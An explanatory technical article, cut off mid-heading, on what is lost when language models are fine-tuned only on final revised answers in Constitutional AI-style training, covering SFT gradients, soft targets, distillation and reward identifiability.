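# What is lost when models learn values only from final revised answers

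## How does a model learn values from revised answers?

A language model can produce much of the material that teaches it values. Developers give the model a question, and it drafts an answer, critiques the draft against a written principle, and rewrites the draft to meet the critique. The developers then train a model on the question and the revised answer. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the best-known version of this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), and named it after its short list of principles, the "constitution". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rewriting step, which Anthropic still uses to make some of its training data.

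The training set includes only the revised answer. It leaves out the draft, the critique, the principle and any hesitation by the reviser (the model or person that rewrites the draft). This keeps the method simple, but it may affect value generalization, meaning how far values taught on some prompts govern behaviour in situations unlike them. A revised answer shows what to write in one case, but it doesn't necessarily show what was wrong with the draft or how difficult the decision was.

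### Tokens, targets and pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens of the answer before position $t$. To write an answer, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, a lower one favours the most likely tokens, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even.

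Take an example from Bai and colleagues. A user asks for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the revised answer begins "Hacking into your neighbor's wifi is an invasion of their privacy". Suppose a model has read as far as "is" and gives probability 0.4 to "an", 0.3 to "illegal" and 0.05 to "easy", with the rest spread over other tokens. (These numbers, and the ones below, are invented for illustration.)

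Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, raises the probability of given example answers, token by token. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining, the earlier and much larger phase in which a model learns to predict text in general. The main differences lie in the data and in a mask over the prompt, so that the model learns to predict answers and not users' questions. For one example the loss is

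$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

After "is", the model in the example has a loss of $-\log 0.4 \approx 0.92$. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives "an" a probability of 1. The training label here is a hard target, which means it gives probability 1 to one token, "an", and 0 to all others. "Illegal" and "easy" both get 0, although "illegal" would continue a sound answer and "easy" a bad one.

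A soft target spreads probability over several tokens. Suppose the reviser's probabilities were 0.5 for "an", 0.35 for "illegal" and 0.001 for "easy". Training moves the score of each token in proportion to the gap between the target's probability and the model's. Under the hard target, "an" gets an upward push of 0.6, "illegal" a downward push of 0.3 and "easy" a downward push of only 0.05, so the acceptable alternative is pushed down more than the bad one. Under the soft target, "an" and "illegal" both rise a little and "easy" falls. This difference would average out over many revised answers to the same prompt, but not with only one.

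The standard argument for soft targets comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A picture of a BMW has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, they wrote, but a far larger one than of passing for a carrot, and such ratios between wrong answers show how a model tends to generalize. Hinton and colleagues gave the name distillation to the training of a small model on a larger model's probabilities. The word has since widened. Lambert also uses it for plain training on another model's text, and in that sense SFT on a reviser's answers is already distillation, with hard targets. Where a student model learns from a teacher's full probabilities, KL divergence measures how far the student's distribution $Q$ still lies from the teacher's distribution $P$:

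$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$, and it equals zero when the two distributions match.

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. The draft that helps with the wifi break-in and the revised answer that declines would make a natural pair. Developers commonly use such pairs to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score $r$. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$:

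$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

One argument for training on pairs of answers is that properties such as harmlessness, politeness and tone are hard to specify as a single "correct" response, according to a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Lambert adds that preference training works on whole answers, while SFT works on tokens, and that it also shows the model which answers to avoid.

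Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose a model judges which of two answers about the wifi is less harmful and gives the second a probability of 0.9. The model is well calibrated if it picks the right answer in about nine out of ten comparisons where it gives 0.9. A soft target is only as reliable as the calibration of the model that supplies it. Calibration is harder to judge for values, because somebody has to decide what counts as right.

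### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues began with a helpful-only model, which human feedback had trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They gave it red-team prompts, which people write to bait a model into harmful output, and sampled a draft response to each. In the wifi example, the model agreed at once and named a fictitious app for the job.

Next they appended a request for a critique, taken from one of 16 principles. Each principle pairs an instruction to criticise with an instruction to revise. The principle in the wifi example is broad and covers anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". Others are narrower, such as one about whether the answer suits young children and another about whether it sounds like a sensitive friend or therapist. Many of the 16 overlap, and Bai and colleagues say they chose them in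 an ad hoc way for research purposes.

In its critique, the model said that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The matching instruction then asked for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the model wrote an answer advising against the plan for both reasons.

Bai and colleagues then joined the original prompt to the revised answer. The result had the same format as the original prompt and draft, so they could run the loop again with a newly drawn principle. They ran it four times for every prompt. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so they added worked examples of both to its context.

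Bai and colleagues used 182,831 red-team prompts, of which people wrote 42,496 and a pretrained model generated 140,335 from examples. Each prompt had four revisions, for a total of 731,324 revised answers, all sampled at temperature 1. To preserve helpfulness, they added 135,296 ordinary human-written prompts with two answers each from the helpful-only model, for another 270,592 answers. They fine-tuned a model for one pass over the combined data and called the result SL-CAI, where SL stands for supervised learning.

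Fine-tuning started from a pretrained model, not the helpful-only model that had written the drafts. Training on the revised answers was therefore not on-policy, meaning the model was not learning from answers it had just produced itself. The fault in each draft was also the helpful-only model's, and the pretrained model may or may not have shared it.

### What stays out of the training set

The examples that SL-CAI learned from hold a prompt and a revised answer. The pipeline produced a good deal more than that:

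- The draft. There was one for each of the 182,831 red-team prompts, and it often contained harmful content, so the set of drafts was also a large collection of answers to avoid.
- The critique. Each revision had its own, which makes about 731,000 of them.
- The principle. The training example does not record which of the 16 guided the rewrite.
- The reviser's probabilities. At temperature 1 every token is a random draw, and the data keep the token and drop the odds. A second run could have produced a different answer.

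The missing critique matters more in some cases than in others. Little is lost in the wifi example, because the revised answer repeats both of the critique's objections. More is lost in another example from Bai and colleagues, in which a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught and the draft offers tips. The first critique is that this encourages crime, and the first revised answer describes stealing as unethical and illegal and suggests food banks. The second critique identifies no problems. The third is that the language should be stronger, and the third revised answer adds a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth is that frank talk of illegality "may be too intense for young children", and the last revised answer no longer mentions the law, but says that stealing is wrong and can hurt people.

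The user's question doesn't mention a child. A reader who has the critique and the principle can see that the revision left out the law for the sake of imagined young readers. But a model that learns only from the revised answer could just as well learn that legality is irrelevant.

Later versions of the method leave out the same material. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critique consists of a rationale and a list of required changes, but the SFT data contain only the initial prompt and the revised answer. The reviser is also instructed not to refer directly to the initial answer, which keeps the revised answer from revealing the draft.

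A model trained only on final revised answers can learn their accidental features along with their values. In a small replication of Constitutional AI, *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on 10,000 questions paired with final revised answers, many of which ended in strings of repeated emojis. After both stages of training, the model tended to repeat polite closing sentences, which Zhang attributes to the emojis. SFT raises the probability of everything in the revised answer, and a hard target doesn't mark the refusal as the purpose of the revision or the emojis as noise.

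Bai and colleagues give two accounts of which revisions they used for fine-tuning. In the introduction they write that they fine-tune on "the final revised responses", but in the method section they write that they use the revisions "from all revisional steps". They also report separate models trained on the revisions up to the first, second, third or fourth round. Lambert describes the method as keeping only the final answer, and Zhang implemented it that way. The account in the method section is more specific and probably correct.

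A model trained on all four revisions gets four answers to the grocery question, three that mention the law and one that does not, so it learns roughly what range of replies is acceptable. It cannot learn that the fourth answer replaced the first, because all four have equal weight and no order. A model trained only on the final answer doesn't learn the range either.

### The second stage, and why its gain is hard to read

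Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers converse with the models and pick the better of two replies at each turn. They converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. SL-CAI was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than a model that had learned from human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than either model.

The second stage of Constitutional AI uses comparisons between answers. SL-CAI generated two answers to each red-team prompt. A separate feedback model, typically a pretrained language model, was given both answers and a principle, and assigned each answer a probability of being the better one. Bai and colleagues used these probabilities as labels. They trained a preference model, also called a reward model, on the resulting 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness and on 135,296 human comparisons for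 helpfulness. They then trained SL-CAI against the preference model with reinforcement learning to produce RL-CAI. Crowdworkers found RL-CAI much more harmless than SL-CAI and more harmless than the models trained with human feedback.

Comparisons may carry information about values that revised answers lack, but this experiment cannot show it, because too much else changed between the stages.

| | Supervised stage | Comparison stage |
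|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained model | SL-CAI |
| Prompts | 182,831 red-team and 135,296 helpfulness prompts | The same, plus 491,142 red-team and 474,300 helpfulness prompts |
| Answers used in training | Revisions and helpful answers from the helpful-only model | Fresh answers from the model in training |
| Source of the values signal | Helpful-only model as reviser | Feedback model as judge |
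| Principles | 16 for critique and revision | A different 16 for comparison |

RL-CAI received all of SL-CAI's training and then a long further course of training on nearly a million additional prompts. It also learned from answers it generated during that training, so the training could correct the model's current mistakes. Either difference might have produced a good part of the gain even with a training signal other than comparisons. Bai and colleagues also did not intend the supervised stage to stand alone. They describe its main purpose as shifting the model's answers so that reinforcement learning would need less exploration and less time.

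The comparison stage did not use the discarded drafts either. Each pair consisted of two answers from SL-CAI, a model already trained on revisions, and no pair compared a draft with its own revision. A cleaner test would fine-tune two copies of one model on the same revised answers, then train one copy on more revised answers and the other on draft-and-revision pairs for the same prompts, with equal amounts of training. In practice, developers tend to use both revised answers and comparisons between answers. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses the company's current constitution to produce answers in line with its values and to rank possible answers.

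Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, show that when preference training after SFT improves a model, the comparisons may not be the cause. They studied instruction following, not values. A common recipe at the time was SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, then preference training with the stronger GPT-4 as judge. The second step could raise a model's win rate by more than ten percentage points. But SFT alone on answers from GPT-4 matched or beat the full recipe for every base model they tried, so most of the apparent benefit of comparisons had come from using a stronger model. This explanation does not fit Constitutional AI well, because the judge there was usually a plain pretrained model with no obvious advantage over the reviser. Even so, a gain from its second stage could also have a cause other than the comparisons.

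A more recent staged test concerns values directly and comes closer to comparing drafts with revisions. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) worked with seven experts in fields such as Islamic ethics, theology and jurisprudence. Over about a year, the experts looked for prompts that existing models answered badly by the standards of the Islamic tradition, then wrote, edited or adapted better answers. This produced about 2,800 SFT examples and 5,400 preference pairs, each matching a curated answer with one the experts had marked unacceptable.

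In this experiment, the curated answers alone brought most of the measurable improvement. Expert assessors compared the models on 150 new prompts without knowing which model was which. They preferred the SFT model to the baseline in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. When they compared the SFT model with one also trained on the preference pairs, they preferred the model with both kinds of data in 28.0% of judgements and the SFT model in 20.9%, a gap that chance could explain (p = .166).

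With 150 prompts, the test could easily miss a modest benefit from the rejected answers, so it does not show that they add nothing. Still, the pattern is the opposite of what Constitutional AI, by Bai and colleagues, would suggest, possibly because the experts' pairs used stored answers from several models, whereas SL-CAI trained on its own fresh answers. If so, part of the large gain in Constitutional AI came from using fresh answers rather than from the comparisons, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

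## What can a single final answer tell the model?

The experiments described so far changed several things at once, so none isolates what a single revised answer leaves out. A small calculation can isolate some of it.

Suppose a user plans to quit a steady job to write a novel and asks an assistant for its opinion. For simplicity, assume only three answers are possible. Answer A names the main risk and wishes the user luck. Answer B praises the plan and skips the risk. Answer C asks about savings before offering a view. The reviser would write A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. The model in training assigns them probabilities of 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05, so its draft is usually B.

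### How one answer moves the probabilities

A model first computes a score for each option, called a logit, and then converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss compares these probabilities with a target $q$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i = -\sum_i q_i z_i + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

With a hard target on A, only $-\log p_A$ remains, which is the SFT loss from the previous section. The second form makes the gradient easy to find, because the derivative of its last term with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$:

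$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = p_i - q_i$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative number in the last two rows below means that the logit rises.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviser's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model's probability | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Gradient, hard target on A | −0.9 | +0.85 | +0.05 |
| Gradient, soft target | −0.5 | +0.55 | −0.05 |

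Both targets push B down strongly because the model gives B far more probability than they do, even though neither target records that B was the draft. SFT can therefore train a model away from a draft that isn't in the data, if the model being trained is the one that tends to write it. Bai and colleagues did not meet that condition, because a different model had written the drafts. If the model they trained gave B a probability of only 0.1, a hard target on A would push B down by 0.1 instead of 0.85.

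Only C's logit moves in opposite directions under the two targets. It falls under the hard target and rises under the soft one, as the logit for "illegal" did in the wifi example.

Under the hard target, C's probability rises at first even though its logit falls, because B's logit falls much faster. If each step moves the logits by the full gradient, the first step raises C from 0.05 to 0.072, almost the same as under the soft target (0.074). By the third step C is back below 0.05 and heading for zero, while under the soft target it heads for 0.1. So the choice of target affects C much more after heavy training on the same answer than after one light pass.

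Real answers are long, and the same gradient applies at each token of the revised answer. The draft loses probability at the token where the two texts first differ. After that token, SFT never trains on the draft's wording, so it gives no direct signal about which later sentence contained the fault.

The calculation also covers only one prompt, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula for this spillover. Training on an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ changes the log-probabilities at another prompt $x'$ by approximately

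$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{G}$ is the vector of gradients from the table. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a parameter change made for $x$ also moves the logits at $x'$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The formula applies directly only to the first token of an answer, but it shows where value generalization comes from in SFT. Candour learned from the question about the novel carries over to a question about a friend's business plan to the extent that the network already processes the two prompts alike. The reviser's reason for preferring A affects the update only through whatever part of it appears in the answer.

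### Sampled answers and best answers

The term "hard target" covers two procedures with very different results. In the first, developers sample an answer from the reviser's probabilities and train on it. Over many draws, 60% of the labels are A, 30% are B and 10% are C, and the average gradient equals the soft-target gradient. After 100 draws, the observed share of A has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100} \approx 0.05$. Sampling adds noise, but with enough data it recovers the reviser's probabilities.

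Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, calculated how much data is enough. In the worst case, with $S$ possible inputs, $A$ possible labels and $n$ samples, the student's error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{SA/n}$ with sampled labels and to $S/n$ with full soft targets. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many sampled labels but only ten times as many soft targets. The soft-target rate also doesn't depend on the number of possible labels, which is enormous for written answers.

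Zhao and Zhu also studied a compromise that stores only the teacher's probability for the sampled label. Simply weighting each example by that probability biases the student, which converges on the squares of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, the student would end at 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which makes the reviser look much surer of A than it was. Zhao and Zhu had to replace the cross-entropy loss to remove the bias.

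The second procedure keeps only the best answer. Developers follow it when they set the reviser's temperature to zero, or sample several revisions and keep the one with the highest score. Every label is then A, and the loss reaches its minimum when the model gives A a probability of 1. The reviser's distribution had an entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of

$$H(q) = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i \approx 1.3 \text{ bits}$$

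and the labels preserve none of it. A reviser with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would have produced the same data, and so would one with 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. More examples don't help, because they repeat the same label.

Constitutional AI used the first procedure, sampling at a temperature of 1. But the guarantee for sampled labels requires many independent answers to the same prompt, and Constitutional AI instead rewrote one draft four times in succession. A model trained on such data has to combine evidence from different prompts. If the reviser chooses candour on about 60% of similar questions, the model can learn that rate, but not whether the reviser is unsure about each question or is certain about every one and chooses candour for 60% of them.

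Small preferences are also hard to detect from few examples. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, consider a question with two possible answers, where the demonstrator gives the right one with probability $1/2 + 2\varepsilon$. A learner that must give one answer needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's success rate. For a demonstrator who is right 52% of the time, that means about 10,000. A learner that may submit both answers and count the better one needs no demonstrations, but an assistant usually has to give a single answer. A single soft target of 0.52 and 0.48 would show the same preference, if the reviser's probabilities are reliable.

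How much a soft target adds depends on how many examples there are. In *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022) count the comparisons that a label implies. A hard label on A implies that A beats B and A beats C, and a soft label also ranks B against C. With 100 options, one hard label implies 99 comparisons and one soft label implies 4,950. Their theory predicts that hard labels do about as well when each class has many examples, and that soft labels do much better when each has one or fewer. Value questions with a single revised answer look more like the second case. The match is only approximate, though, because they studied image classes that recur from picture to picture, while each question to an assistant has its own set of possible answers.

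### The answer as evidence about values

Even if a model matched the reviser's probabilities on every training prompt, more than one set of values could explain them. Suppose a revised answer is candid and short. If the draft was evasive and short, the revision is evidence that the reviser values candour. If the draft was candid and long, the revision is evidence that the reviser values brevity, but the SFT example is identical in both cases.

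Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put this kind of argument in a general form. They wrote about robots that learn from people, and they treat every piece of feedback as a choice. Two things define the choice. One is the choice set $\mathcal{C}$, the options that the person could have picked. The other is a grounding function $\psi$, which maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. A person with reward function $r$ then picks option $c^*$ with probability

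$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c^*)))}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c)))}$$

$\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The learner starts with prior beliefs about $r$ and updates them by Bayes' rule. With written answers, the grounding maps each answer to itself, so what the learner infers depends on the choice set.

Suppose the reviser is equally likely to value candour or brevity. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it has the valued quality and 0 if not, and $\beta$ is 2. If the draft is evasive and short, a reviser who values candour prefers a candid, short revision with probability 0.88. One who values brevity is indifferent and picks it with probability 0.5. Seeing both the draft and the revision therefore raises the probability that the reviser values candour to 0.64. If the draft is instead candid and long, the same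 revision lowers that probability to 0.36. Without the draft, a learner might assume that the reviser chose among all four combinations of candid or evasive and short or long. Under that assumption, both kinds of reviser pick the candid, short answer with probability 0.44, so seeing it leaves the probability of candour at 0.5. Five revisions seen with their evasive, short drafts would raise that probability to 0.94, while five hundred candid, short answers seen without drafts would leave it at 0.5.

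In this example, the final answer is still strong evidence against a reviser who values evasiveness or length, because such a reviser would have picked it with a probability of only 0.06. Jeon and colleagues distinguish a demonstration, which a person prefers to everything else they could have done, from an improvement, which they prefer only to the robot's original attempt. A demonstration rules out more reward functions than a single comparison does. In their simulations, a robot that could request either kind of feedback learned most from demonstrations early on and from comparisons later, when its estimate needed refining. The usual order of SFT followed by preference training matches this pattern.

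But a revised answer is a demonstration only if the reviser chose it over every other answer, and revisers start from a draft and often keep much of it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, raise this problem for people who correct an assistant's emails or code. A user may improve the text only partly, in which case the edited text is still far from the best answer and imitating it teaches the model the remaining faults. The edit still provides a valid comparison, since the edited text is at least better than the original. Misra and colleagues also extract a third signal from the same record, the size of the edit, which measures how far the original fell short. A training set of final answers lacks this signal because it contains the same kind of example whether the reviser approved the draft untouched or rewrote it completely.

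A learner that assumes the wrong choice set can do worse than one that learns nothing. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate this with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping kept them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will conclude that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

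Freedman and colleagues then simulated the error in small grid worlds with lava to avoid and a goal to reach. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot learned as if the person had considered and rejected that route, and it inferred a badly wrong reward. In tests with random choice sets, most errors were mild, and the median loss was zero for every type of error. The worst type occurred when the person's options and the robot's assumed options each included some that the other lacked, and the best option was only in the robot's set. A reviser who considers only small edits to a draft has fewer options than the learner assumes. This type of error is usually milder, but it also caused the badly wrong reward in the lava test.

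SFT does not explicitly perform any of this inference. The formalism shows what an ideal learner could infer from the data, but a network trained on final answers may behave as if it had drawn a conclusion the data leave open.

### What later processing cannot restore

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the limit precise. Let $V$ be the reviser's values, $X$ the prompt, $Y$ the revised answer, $D$ the draft and $K$ the critique. Write $I$ for mutual information, the number of bits by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Then

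$$I(V; Y \mid X) \le I(V; Y, D, K \mid X)$$

Discarding the draft and critique can lose information about the reviser's values but never add any, and no later computation on the remaining data can recover what was lost. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a similar rule for reward functions. If two reward functions produce the same data, anything computed from those data will also be the same for both. Training a reward model or a second student only on the final answers therefore can't resolve what those answers leave ambiguous about the reviser's values.

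The two sides of the inequality are equal when the draft and critique add nothing to what the prompt and revised answer already reveal. This happens when the revised answer repeats the critique's objections, as in the wifi example, or when the draft is predictable. For example, if a helpful-only model agrees to every harmful request, a learner that knows this can infer the draft's main fault without seeing it. The inequality also leaves out what the model learned elsewhere. A pretrained model has already learned a great deal about candour and brevity, and in the formula of Jeon and colleagues this knowledge belongs in the prior. A good prior can settle what one answer leaves open, but it may replace this reviser's values with common ones.

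Skalse and colleagues also compare kinds of data in the limit of infinite examples, and their results extend the contrast between sampled and best-only answers. If the reviser's choices follow the exponential formula, their frequencies show how much better one answer is than another. In the novel example, A's lead over B in reward is proportional to $\ln(0.6/0.3) \approx 0.69$ and its lead over C to $\ln(0.6/0.1) \approx 1.79$, so the reviser rates C well below B. Best-only data show only that A leads. The extra detail depends on the reviser's randomness having exactly this form, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely for people. The model also doesn't need that detail if it only has to choose the best action in the setting where it learned. Data from an optimal demonstrator are among the most ambiguous sources in their comparison, but the reward functions that fit the data all make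 the same behaviour optimal in that setting, so the ambiguity matters when the setting changes.

### When varied prompts can replace the missing drafts

Candour and brevity were impossible to separate above because the revised answer had both, but other prompts require a choice between them. If a user asks about a medical treatment with many side effects, for example, an answer can be candid and long or evasive and short. With the same numbers as before, a reviser who values candour writes the long answer with probability 0.88, and one who values brevity does so with probability 0.12. Seeing the long answer, even without a draft, therefore raises the probability that the reviser values candour from 0.5 to 0.88. Between three and four draft-and-revision pairs of the earlier kind would provide as much evidence.

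Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions can explain an optimal agent's behaviour in one fixed environment. If the learner can choose the environments freely, it needs only a small number of them, growing logarithmically, to identify the reward function as precisely as behaviour allows. The remaining ambiguity is mostly about units, such as whether the reward is in dollars or cents. The result depends on choosing the environments well, because a thousand prompts on which all plausible values lead to the same answer are no more informative than one.

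Sometimes a learner can answer well without resolving the ambiguity. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that have several acceptable answers, only one of which appears in the data. In the simplest case there are two possible standards. Put in terms of values, one accepts only a refusal, and the other accepts either a refusal or help. If the demonstrator always refuses, both standards fit the data no matter how much is collected, because final answers don't show whether the absent answer was wrong or just unused. Joshi and colleagues prove that a learner that maximises likelihood, as SFT does, may then help on new prompts even if the stricter standard is the true one. This is a worst case, and a real network that had seen only refusals would most likely refuse. A careful learner can also avoid the error by refusing, since both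 standards accept a refusal.

Joshi and colleagues extend this idea to many standards with a simple algorithm:

1. Give every candidate standard a weight of 1.
2. For each prompt, give the answer that has the most total weight behind it.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer and delete every standard that rejects it.
4. Double the weight of each remaining standard that would have rejected the learner's own answer.

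The total weight never grows, and each mistake doubles the weight of the true standard. The learner therefore makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes with $N$ standards, or about ten with a thousand standards. It does this without seeing a rejected answer or finding out whether its own was wrong. The guarantee holds only if the demonstrator is always right and the true standard is on the list. The first condition fails if a reviser only partly improves a draft.

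Varying the prompts cannot fill every gap in what final answers reveal about values. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that experts who act in different environments can in some cases reveal the reward function up to a constant. But no number of experts is enough when the situation includes exogenous variables, which the agent's actions cannot influence. A reward attached to such a variable doesn't affect the agent's choices, so they cannot reveal it. For example, a model that only answers questions cannot influence who can log in to a server, so its answers need not show how it would weigh that access as an agent able to change it.

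Skalse and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion about transfer. They consider rewards that may depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. If actions have different consequences in the new environment, a broad class of data leaves the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the consequences differ, even with infinite examples. The proof allows any reward function, however strange, while a trained network probably favours simpler ones. Success in the new environment still depends on biases like this one, because the data alone don't determine the reward.

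Two values that could explain the final answers to Constitutional AI's red-team prompts are "avoid helping people do harm" and "refuse whatever sounds dangerous". Both would lead a model to decline the wifi request, so no number of similar requests would distinguish them. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process would, because it sounds dangerous but is harmless. The helpfulness prompts in the same training set probably included some questions like this, for which the final answer alone would be enough to tell the two values apart.

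## What do soft targets keep that a final answer does not?

A well-chosen prompt, such as the question about the frozen process, can settle what final answers leave open. Soft targets can help without new prompts, and good evidence from image and speech recognition shows that they make a student model generalize better. But a pipeline that has kept only the revised answers has discarded the probabilities needed for soft targets. Newer methods can produce soft targets from a finished text, but those probabilities are not the reviser's.

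### Learning a digit from pictures of other digits

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network trained on 60,000 of them made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors after training on the hard labels, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities.

The large network was nearly certain about most digits, so much of what it had learned lay in the ratios between tiny probabilities. For one handwritten 2, it might assign "3" a probability of one in a million and "7" one in a billion, and for another 2 the reverse. Probabilities this small have almost no effect on the loss, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them by dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ before converting the logits to probabilities. At $T = 20$, the value they used here, the target for the first 2 gives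 "3" half as much weight as "2", and "7" a little over a third.

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of its mistakes came from one parameter, the bias that controls how readily the network outputs "3". When they raised it, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose the size of the increase using the test set, which inflates the 98.6% somewhat. Even so, the student could only have learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

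Something similar could happen with values. If asking about the user's savings is never the reviser's first choice, a training set of best answers will contain no examples of it. Soft targets would still show which prompts brought the reviser close to asking. If the digit result carries over, the student might then ask too rarely, but on roughly the right prompts.

In the speech experiment, an acoustic model with 85 million parameters classified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly after training on about 2,000 hours of speech. With hard labels and only 3% of the data, accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then fell sharply. With soft targets on the same 3%, it settled at 57.0%. Those soft targets came from a model trained on the full set, so they carried information from the other 97%. Soft targets from a reviser could help in the same way if the reviser knows much more about good answers than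 its few revisions show.

### Why good calibration is not enough

A target can be soft without containing any of this information. Label smoothing takes a hard target and spreads a small share $\alpha$ of the probability evenly over all $K$ options:

$$y_k^{\text{LS}} = y_k (1 - \alpha) + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

In the example of the user who wants to quit a job and write a novel, smoothing a hard target on answer A with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives a probability of 0.93 to A and 0.03 each to B and C. The smoothed target is less extreme than the hard one, but it gives empty praise and a sensible question the same probability, as if they were equally good answers.

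Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that label smoothing improves calibration. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it cut the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy from 15 percentage points to 2.4. But networks trained with label smoothing made poor teachers. On MNIST, label smoothing lowered the teacher's error rate from 0.67% to 0.59% but raised the student's from 0.74% to 0.91%.

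Müller and colleagues traced the problem to the teacher's internal representations. Without smoothing, images of one class spread out in a broad cluster, and an image's position reflects which other classes it resembles. Smoothing rewards the network for placing every image at the same distance from all the wrong classes, so the cluster shrinks and the information about resemblances is lost. Müller and colleagues also estimated, for two classes, how much information the difference between the teacher's logits carried about the input image. With smoothing, the estimate fell towards one bit, which is only enough to identify the class.

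Later work disputes how general the damage is. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports that smoothing and distillation are compatible in image classification and machine translation, and that smoothing loses its effectiveness mainly when there are many classes or when some are much rarer than others. Token vocabularies have both properties, but the translation results suggest that smoothing can still work despite them.

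A reviser's soft targets can pass a calibration test and still be nearly useless for distillation. Suppose the reviser's first choice, A, is the best answer in 60% of the cases where the reviser gives it a probability of 0.6. The reviser would be equally well calibrated on its first choice whether it gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 or 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but only the second set ranks B above C.

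### How closely students match their teachers

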